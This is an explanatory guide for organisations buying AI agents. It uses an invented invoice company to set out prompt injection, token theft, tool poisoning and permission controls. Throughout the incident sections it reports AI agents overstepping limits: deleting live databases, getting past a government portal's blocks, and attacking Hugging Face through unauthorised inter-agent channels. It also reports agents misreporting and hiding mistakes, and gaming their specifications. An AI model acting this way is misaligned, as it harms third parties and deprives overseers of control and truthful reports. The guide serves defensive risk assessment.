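Suppose the company lets the invoice agent edit supplier records during a move to a new accounting system, and an administrator withdraws the permission afterwards. The settings page now shows that the agent cannot edit records, but the running agent still uses the permission it loaded at start-up. A fraudster's hidden passage could still get the agent to change a supplier's bank account until somebody restarts it.

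The joint guidance describes a similar failure in an agent that handles support tickets. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without examining its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using stored permission decisions to call account-management functions, although each request should require a new check. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

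Permissions can also become outdated without anyone changing them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. The framework includes the risk of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. If the provider replaces the invoice agent's model with a more capable one, the company's tokens keep working, and nothing prompts the company to reconsider what they allow. Kantara also lists identities that remain after an agent is retired and dormant credentials that an attacker could use.

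The company can test for stale permissions in an afternoon. It starts the agent in a copy of its systems, withdraws one permission without restarting anything, and asks the agent to perform an action that requires that permission. If the action succeeds, some component is relying on an outdated permission check.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens from a chat agent

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections on the customers' behalf. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts.

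Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks the attacker as UNC6395, describes the thefts in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They began no later than 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the records for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The attacker then queried details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, retrieved up to 10,000 support cases at a time, and later exported large volumes of data.

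Google concluded that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud services and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Support cases may contain these because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in a password or key. One connection to a sales tool could therefore give the attacker access to systems that had no link with Drift.

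Salesloft later reported, based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from there. The attack did not require prompt injection, so the customers would have lost their data even if Drift's language model had resisted every planted instruction.

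Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure includes organisations that were exposed but may not have lost anything. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that attackers compromised hundreds of customers over ten days.

On 20 August, at least twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Revoking only the access tokens would have achieved little, because software can exchange a refresh token, which lasts longer, for new access tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Customers could have disconnected Drift earlier only if they had noticed something wrong in their own logs.

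The first description of the damage was too narrow. When Google published its account on 26 August, Salesloft was saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A customer that had relied on Salesloft's first statement would have left its other connections open.

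According to Google, the email tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not reach a customer's other email accounts. Least privilege limited the damage, even though the theft happened at the provider. Google also reported that the logs survived, although the attacker deleted the query jobs. It told customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", which they could do because the connection has its own user identity.

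The invoice agent's provider would be in a similar position to Salesloft, holding tokens for the company's mailbox, order system and payment system, probably alongside those of many other customers. A thief who stole the company's tokens could act in its accounts without touching its network. The company can check for itself how long its tokens last, what they permit, and whether they work from a computer outside the provider's network, but it can't directly see how well the provider guards them.

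### Tools that are not what they seem

An agent chooses tools by their names and descriptions. The six agencies warn that misleading descriptions make this choice unreliable and that models select persuasively described tools more often. In the invented company, the agent could choose a tool described as "the official, most accurate supplier lookup, always use first" over one described as "looks up a supplier". Its requests would then go to whoever wrote the more persuasive description.

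A tool's description and the results it returns both enter the model's input, so either can carry a prompt injection. According to the guidance, tools can return "potentially arbitrary instructions" to the model. A tool's developer could therefore attack even an agent that never reads email.

Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate one, or a very similar name. The agencies call this tool or agent squatting. A hurried developer may install the wrong package, or an agent that fetches its own components may install it without anyone seeing the name.

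Checking a tool only at installation does not protect against later changes. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. Fifteen versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Users who had examined an earlier version would have found nothing wrong, and their agents' emails still arrived normally after the update.

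Official software can be compromised in the same way. In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token in Amazon's build process that had too much access to insert a malicious prompt into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, for the Visual Studio Code editor. Users who installed version 1.84.0 of the extension from its official source received a copy that instructed the assistant to delete their files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had prevented the attacker's code from running, and it withdrew and replaced the version.

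The risk is greater when a tool can run code. According to NIST, coding agents often work in environments where keys and tokens are stored unprotected in configuration files or logs. Malicious code that runs there can read those files and send the credentials elsewhere. A less obvious case, which Thakker describes in Help Net Security, is a company that gives its agent only a short-lived token but leaves the refresh token in the same place. He calls the refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name".

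A buyer can "pin" a tool by approving one version and blocking automatic updates. Systems pinned to an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received its extra line. Pinning doesn't work for a tool that runs on its maker's own server, because the maker can change the tool's behaviour without the buyer installing anything. For these tools, the buyer can at least save a copy of each description and have a simple program report any changes. The buyer can also restrict what the tool can reach. The attack through GitHub's MCP server depended on the agent having access to private code as well as public issues, so a token limited to the public code would have kept the private code out of reach.

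### How trouble spreads from one agent to the next

The invented company may later add a second agent that keeps supplier records up to date. The payment agent would consult it and accept its answers. If a fraudster gets the records agent to confirm a false bank account, the payment agent receives that confirmation from a source it trusts and sees no suspicious email. The joint guidance warns that when an attacker compromises one agent, the harm can reach any agent that fully trusts it and then spread further.

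Agents prove their identity to one another with keys or tokens, which a thief can steal if an organisation shares them between agents or never changes them. A genuine message can also be wrong. In the example, the records agent signs its answer with its own key. The valid signature confirms who sent the answer, but not whether the bank account is right.

An ordinary fault can spread in the same way, even when no attacker caused it. In the agencies' scenario, one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out actions. A small flaw in the orchestration makes them replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks back and forth, until the growing number of tool calls strains the system and some calls fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented results, which the next agents accept as true. In this state, one of them selects a malicious or badly configured tool, whose output compromises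 another agent and exposes sensitive documents.

The number of calls can grow very quickly. Suppose an agent can't match an invoice and splits the job into two subtasks, each of which also fails and splits in two. After ten rounds, a single invoice has generated 2,047 tasks, counting the original. The company may discover this through a large bill, or because the order system has stopped responding to everyone else. Attackers can cause such overloads with what the agencies call sponge attacks, which consume as much computing power, memory or tool access as possible. A limit of 30 tasks per invoice would stop the splitting in the fourth round, and the company can test the limit by submitting an invoice that matches no order.

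In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during cyber security evaluations. Biometric Update reports that an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised channel between them, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

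These agents were being tested for hacking ability, so the case is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. It does show that when agents can communicate and a token works for whoever presents it, a leak to one agent lets the others use it too. The agents could also communicate despite the intended isolation, which gives buyers a reason to ask how a provider has tested the separation between agents rather than whether it has any.

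### Narrower authority for each agent

Most of the remedies start with the agent's own identity. The joint guidance recommends that each agent have unique keys or certificates and a place in a trusted registry, and that any agent or key not in the registry be denied access. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, which would catch the leftover identities on Kantara's list. The agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

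Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. A token that expires after ten minutes would have been useless to the Drift attacker by the next day, unless the attacker had also stolen a refresh token. Ordinary "bearer" tokens work for anyone who holds them, but developers can bind a token to a cryptographic key or a particular machine so that a copy does not work elsewhere. NIST names Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) as one such method. Neither measure helps much if the thief controls the machine that requests the tokens, because the thief can use it to request another.

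Some companies keep credentials away from the agent entirely. A separate program called a proxy receives the agent's request, attaches the credential and forwards it, so a hijacked agent has no token to reveal. But Thakker warns that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. He adds that sharing one credential behind the proxy makes all agents look the same in the logs, and that storing credentials on the agent's own machine only moves the secret. He would therefore give the proxy a list of permitted destinations and have it verify each agent separately.

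Every call also needs its own permission check, made by something other than the model. The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. Such a check can only be as precise as the permission it enforces. A traditional token might say that the agent may make payments. An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows much narrower grants. For the packaging supplier's invoice, a simplified version might contain:

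```
action:      schedule_payment
supplier:    the packaging supplier
account:     the one in the supplier records
max_amount:  EUR 8,400
valid_for:   10 minutes
```

If a hidden passage in the invoice led the model to request €84,000, or a payment to a new account, the payment system would reject the request. The company would still have to decide which program issues this grant. If the model can write the grant, the attacker only has to influence the model earlier, when it writes the grant.

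Thakker applies a similar idea to agents that change a company's computing infrastructure. He separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, and applying it requires the same review as an engineer's work. For the invoice agent, this would mean separate identities for preparing a payment and releasing it.

The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, verifying it regularly, and describing each tool in a standard format without persuasive language. Most buyers cannot inspect the code of every connector, but they can ask the provider for its list and test whether they can add a tool that isn't on it.

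### NIST's ten tenets and the missing standards

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They cover both business and consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them by theme:

- Each agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
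- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. For example, preventing a confused deputy attack takes delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, where the same request always gets the same result. Giving agents separate identities therefore solves only part of the problem. NIST also states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which agrees with the warnings about relying on a model's training or a filter.

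It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. According to its August post, tightly scoped, short-lived tokens that work only with a named service are possible today with established standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, which gives software verifiable identities. Work continues on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the limits of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that each handover can only narrow those limits. Methods for binding a consumer's agent to that person's identity are at an early stage.

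NIST began this work sooner than usual. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity programme, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" by this point, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST received around 650 emailed responses to its February 2026 concept paper. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them.

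A buyer can reasonably insist that a provider use the standards that already exist. A provider that still asks for a permanent key with full access to the payment system cannot blame a lack of standards. A buyer has more reason to question a promise to trace authority through a chain of agents from several companies, because the provider has probably built its own method, which another company's agent may not support.

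Claims of NIST compliance also need care, because NIST has so far published only the tenets, in a blog post. A provider that calls its agent identities "NIST-compliant" on that basis is relying on its own interpretation. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations, built and tested in its laboratory with commercial products. Buyers searching for the documents should know that NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because of a September 2026 executive order.

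## Agents that exceed their task without being attacked

An agent can do harm even when no one has sent it malicious emails or stolen its credentials. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about a person who had asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal.

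### Three causes of unintended action

The simplest cause is a misread instruction. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to "clear the unmatched invoices by Friday". She wants it to ask the suppliers for the missing order numbers, but it rejects all the invoices. The patching agent in the joint guidance, which deleted firewall logs at a malicious insider's request, could also have deleted them for an honest administrator who asked it to "clean up the firewall logs" and only wanted old entries archived.

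An agent can also understand its goal but reach it in a way its designers did not intend, which is known as specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. The organisation took security for granted and left it out of the goal. If the invented company judged its agent by the share of invoices that match an order, the agent could improve its score by editing the orders.

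In the third kind of case, the agent takes an action clearly outside its permitted scope, often after a system has refused the action or a person has prohibited it. This looks deliberate, whether or not a language model can intend anything. Clearer wording can prevent a misreading, and a more complete goal can prevent an unwanted shortcut. But an agent that continues after a refusal already had the relevant information, so the buyer needs a control that the agent cannot change.

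Real incidents can have more than one cause. The Australian Signals Directorate treats the gym case as specification gaming, but the assistant also broke the gym's booking rules.

### Replit and PocketOS: two deleted databases

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application with a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database during the freeze, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

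The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have tried to rebuild the database by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan changes without the agent carrying them out. The main weakness was that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the model's input. Separating the databases addresses this by putting live data out of the agent's reach.

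A similar accident happened at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Backups protect against this kind of accident only if the agent cannot delete them.

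Both agents already had the access they needed to delete the data. IT Brew also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. As reported, that figure does not separate accidents from attacks, so it does not show how common cases like these two are.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without permission while researching public spending on medicine. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, used the system to provide statistics to researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The times below are Australian.

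- **19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.** (18 June in the United States): After failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turns to the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, following a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
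- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** The agency's security team finds the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The team confirms the vulnerability and rates the incident as low impact. The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach.
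- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement makes the breach public.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's public statement, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, mentions aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The email adds that the agent also wrote to the server.

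Albanese said the portal had clearly refused the agent, which then "found a way around those blocks". His account fits the third cause better than a misreading. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites as entirely normal, but documents released later record the failed attempt to get non-public data from the health institute, which runs one of those sites.

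OpenAI took about four weeks to notify the agency after documenting the incident. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

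### What the AI companies disclosed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July had more serious effects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards.

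In the same month, models went beyond the exercises set by two outside testers. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of a security exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the agents exactly how they could use it. At the testing company Irregular, a configuration error gave OpenAI's models internet access when they had been told they had none. An invented target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

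Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to TechRadar, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

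Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. TechRadar lists Meta among the companies that disclosed unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed such actions months afterwards.

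OpenAI published six further reports on 16 September, some involving tasks that resemble office work more than hacking. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer but had instructions to cite a web page, so it uploaded its file to the internet and cited that. An invoice agent that did the same could put a supplier's bank details on a public website while trying to document its work.

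### What test incidents imply for a commercial product

Most of these disclosures involve training or evaluation, and many involve models with reduced safeguards. Testers had often told the models to break into something, and some of the models were never released. A buyer therefore cannot use these incidents to estimate how often a commercial invoice agent would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI warns that its six reports are not evidence of how often such incidents occur, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

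One published count suggests that such incidents are rare. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust, says that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. But the count includes only incidents that the laboratory found, and evaluations are too different from work such as processing invoices for the same rate to apply.

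The incidents show what the models can do. A commercial product may have filters and monitoring that a test version lacks, but the buyer then depends on those safeguards continuing to work. The Medicare agent is particularly relevant because it was doing ordinary research, although it too lacked a public product's usual safeguards. The gym, Replit and PocketOS cases happened in everyday use, so reduced test safeguards cannot explain them.

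### How long it took to notice and give notice

OpenAI's accounts and the Australian documents give enough dates to compare three of the incidents:

| Incident | Unauthorised activity | When the developer or tester noticed | Who was told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, by 21 July |
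| UK AI Security Institute test | Between 25 and 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI's alert. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed. The UK institute, by contrast, contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

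An organisation that is notified late can lose its evidence. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar points out that companies typically keep logs for only 90 days. If Services Australia had done so, its records of 19 June would have expired on 17 September, two days after it confirmed the vulnerability. It was still reviewing logs on 18 September. A buyer can set its own log retention period without waiting for a provider to agree to a notice period in the contract.

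### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green summarises them in The National Law Review. The agencies use "SI", the US government's new term for AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

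An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's instructions. In an ordinary cyber security incident a computer system is the target, whereas the new category covers cases in which the agent is the source of the problem. Investigators therefore have to ask why the agent departed from its task.

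If the invoice agent pays a fraudster because of hidden text in an attachment, that is a security incident but not a control incident. Bypassing an approval step to finish the month's invoices on time would be a control incident, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. Lemkin's code freeze was also an explicit limit, so the Replit deletion would probably count if it happened during an evaluation. A provider that reports no control incidents could still have had many successful prompt injections, so a buyer should ask about both.

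The ten practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare:** Limit the agent's access and network connections, build ways to stop it quickly, and expect agents to find configuration errors frequently.
- **Detect:** Define each agent's permitted scope, monitor its actions and reasoning, and keep the monitors and logs out of its reach.
- **Respond:** Preserve evidence, including requests that a control refused. Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, and revoke any credentials they accessed.
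- **Recover:** Rebuild from verified versions, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report:** Notify the affected parties, meet legal reporting duties, and share what others can learn from the incident.

It can be hard to tell injected actions from uninstructed ones. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust's expert objects that when an incident begins, investigators usually don't know why the agent acted. They know which identity it used, what permissions it had and what it did. This is a good reason to delay classifying the action, but the company can stop the agent and revoke its credentials before it knows the cause.

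Mitiga's executive objects instead that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, while many of the organisations harmed were doing neither. He also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The agencies do advise developers to notify affected third parties, including those that were not the final target, but they give an organisation in Services Australia's position little advice on what to do before that notice arrives.

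His company sells security services, so his figures need checking. He says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates use the same time zone. His description of the malicious package agrees with the 15 systems that Anadolu Agency reported. He also counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions and estimates the true number at more than 80, without listing the cases. Information Age reports that OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations. One account may involve many organisations, so this figure is compatible with his estimate but doesn't confirm it.

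### Why the cause is hard to establish

Suppose the invented company finds that its agent scheduled a payment for an invoice with no matching order. Someone has to combine the provider's record of the agent's steps with the logs of the payment and order systems. These records may be held by three companies whose clocks and reference numbers do not match.

Tracing an error is harder if several agents were involved. The joint guidance describes a payment error that results from decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents, each handling only part of the task. An agent may also create further agents that the operator cannot see. Recording everything helps, but it produces very large logs, much of them repetitive or irrelevant.

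Investigators often try to reproduce a fault, but this is difficult when the same input can lead to different actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem. If, hypothetically, the agent had a 1 in 200 chance of making a particular mistake on each attempt, the company would need to run the invoice about 600 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again. That figure holds only if the model, the agent's memory and the connected data have not changed since the original payment.

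The company could ask the agent why it made the payment, but the answer would be newly generated text that could be plausible and false. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored. OpenAI has also reported concealment that looked deliberate, according to IT-Online. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote summaries that they used to continue their work, and included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. One instruction was to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. The joint guidance warns that agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good explanation during a trial is weak evidence too.

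The model's reasoning from before the payment, if the provider has kept it, is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. But it is still text from the same model, so investigators have to compare it with what the agent did. The October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that any AI used for cross-checking come from a different model family. An accountant can confirm, without asking the agent, that no order existed.

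Keeping these records is itself a risk, because prompts and tool results may contain bank details or personal information. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop recognised this tension. NIST plans further guidance on monitoring and logging but has set no deadlines. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns that when an organisation cannot see why an agent made a decision or contain its behaviour, it may have to suspend far more of the system than necessary. The invented company could have to stop every agent and process 1,200 invoices a month by hand because nobody can tell which component approved one bad payment.

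## Setting the limits of the task before seeking a provider

A buyer can set most of an agent's limits before speaking to any provider, because those limits depend on the buyer's own processes, data and bank accounts. The buyer first asks whether something simpler would do the job. It then lists what the agent would read, what the agent would do and which outsiders could send it text. Finally, the buyer grades each action and decides whether to allow it, require approval for it or forbid it.

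### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that reducing or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a blog post that New Business republished, adds the option of automating the process in a lower-risk way.

The invented company has both options. It could pay some regular suppliers based on the delivery record, without an invoice. For the others, it could use a language model only to read the invoice and have a conventional program handle the comparison and payment. An agent is useful mainly when the next step depends on what the last one found, for example when a supplier has delivered half an order or issued a credit note.

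Suppose one invoice in five is an exception of this kind and takes a clerk 15 minutes. That is 240 invoices and 60 hours of work a month, which the company can weigh against the risk. If the work took only five hours, the company could stop here. The rest of the example assumes it goes ahead with an agent for all 1,200 invoices.

### What the agent can reach and who can reach it

The company should compile its lists from the permissions the agent would hold, because a description of the agent's job leaves out things it could do but isn't supposed to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents. One had asked an agent to change a single project but given it access to the whole workspace, and the agent used that access to change other projects too.

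For the invoice agent, the lists might read:

- **Data:** the accounts mailbox, orders, supplier records with bank details, the payment schedule, and the agent's own notes.
- **Actions:** reading email, matching invoices, changing supplier records, scheduling payments, and deleting records. If the mailbox token also permits sending and deleting email, those belong here too.
- **Outsiders:** every supplier, anyone else who knows the mailbox address, and the makers of the connected tools.

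Together, the lists show whether the agent would be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. This agent would be able to do all three if its token allowed it to send email.

### Grading each action

The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. The grades and limits below are invented.

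| Action | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood of error or manipulation | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Medium: hostile text gets in, and private data may get out | High: anyone can write to the mailbox | No, once data has leaked | Allow, for the accounts mailbox only and without permission to send |
| Matching invoices | Low until a payment follows | Medium: formats vary and suppliers make mistakes | Yes | Allow, with a conventional program repeating the comparison |
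| Changing a supplier's bank details | High: every later payment goes to the wrong account | High: fraudsters want exactly this | The record, yes; the money, often not | Forbid; a clerk phones the supplier on a known number |
| Scheduling a payment of up to €500 to an account on file | Low for each payment, high in large numbers | Medium | Until the bank sends the money | Allow, within a daily total |
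| Scheduling a larger payment | High | Medium | Until the bank sends the money | Require approval |
| Deleting records | High: the company loses evidence as well as data | Low in normal work | Only from a backup the agent cannot reach | Forbid |

Likelihood is harder to judge than impact or reversibility. The company can estimate those two fairly well because it knows its own records and bank, but the likelihood of error depends on a model it has not tested and attackers it does not know. It would therefore be prudent to use likelihood only to make a decision stricter, never to relax it. Deleting records therefore remains forbidden, even though the agent would rarely have reason to try it.

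The risk of letting an agent read email is easy to underestimate. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed after their interviews, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the data, but a stranger's instructions can still reach the model through the email it reads.

"Forbid" should mean that the agent's credentials do not permit the action. A sentence in its instructions leaves the permission in place.

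### The maximum exposure

The maximum exposure is the most damage an agent could do with its access before someone stops it. For payments, the company multiplies the number of payments the agent can make in a day by the largest single payment it can make and by the number of days until someone notices.

Suppose the payment system accepts up to 400 payments a day from the agent, each of up to €500, and the accounts team needs two days to spot a problem:

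```
400 payments x EUR 500 x 2 days = EUR 400,000
```

The agent would normally handle about 60 invoices a day. The calculation uses 400 because an attacker who hijacked the agent or stole its token could exceed the normal volume. The €500 limit would not prevent a large loss, because an attacker could split a large sum into many small payments.

The company could instead give the agent a separate bank account for small payments and have the bank refuse anything beyond €10,000 a day in total:

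```
EUR 10,000 x 2 days = EUR 20,000
```

The lower limit need not disrupt ordinary work. If 45 of the 60 daily invoices are for €500 or less and average €180, they total €8,100 a day. The other 15, including the packaging supplier's €8,400 invoice, go to a clerk and are paid from the main account.

Two days may be optimistic. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, the tokens were revoked at least twelve days after the first known theft. In twelve days, the invented company could lose €2.4 million without the daily limit and €120,000 with it.

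How well a limit holds depends on where the company puts it. A limit in the model's instructions can fail as Replit's code freeze did. A limit in the provider's orchestration layer is ordinary code, so hidden text in an invoice cannot override it, but a thief who uses the stolen token directly bypasses that code. The bank adds up the payments itself, regardless of who requests them or why, so its limit holds even if an attacker controls the model, the provider's software and the token, provided that none of the agent's credentials can raise the limit or draw on another account.

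A buyer can check all of this without the provider's help. It can lower the limit to €10 for an hour, then use the agent's credentials to confirm that a request to pay €11 and an attempt to raise the limit both fail.

A payment limit does not protect data. If the mailbox holds five years of invoices, the agent's token exposes about 72,000 of them. Moving everything older than three months to an archive the agent cannot open would reduce that to 3,600.

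### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Approval is the company's main safeguard for larger payments, and recent evidence suggests that people often approve actions they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

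Anthropic describes a more informative experiment in the same article. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A clerk who had to approve all 60 of the invented company's daily invoices would pass 50 requests before the end of each day.

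An automated check by a second model blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. But the testers were working on somebody else's code and had little to lose, whereas a clerk may have to explain a missing €8,400. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check its default.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is less favourable to the check, reporting that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes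 infrastructure, which both articles recommend.

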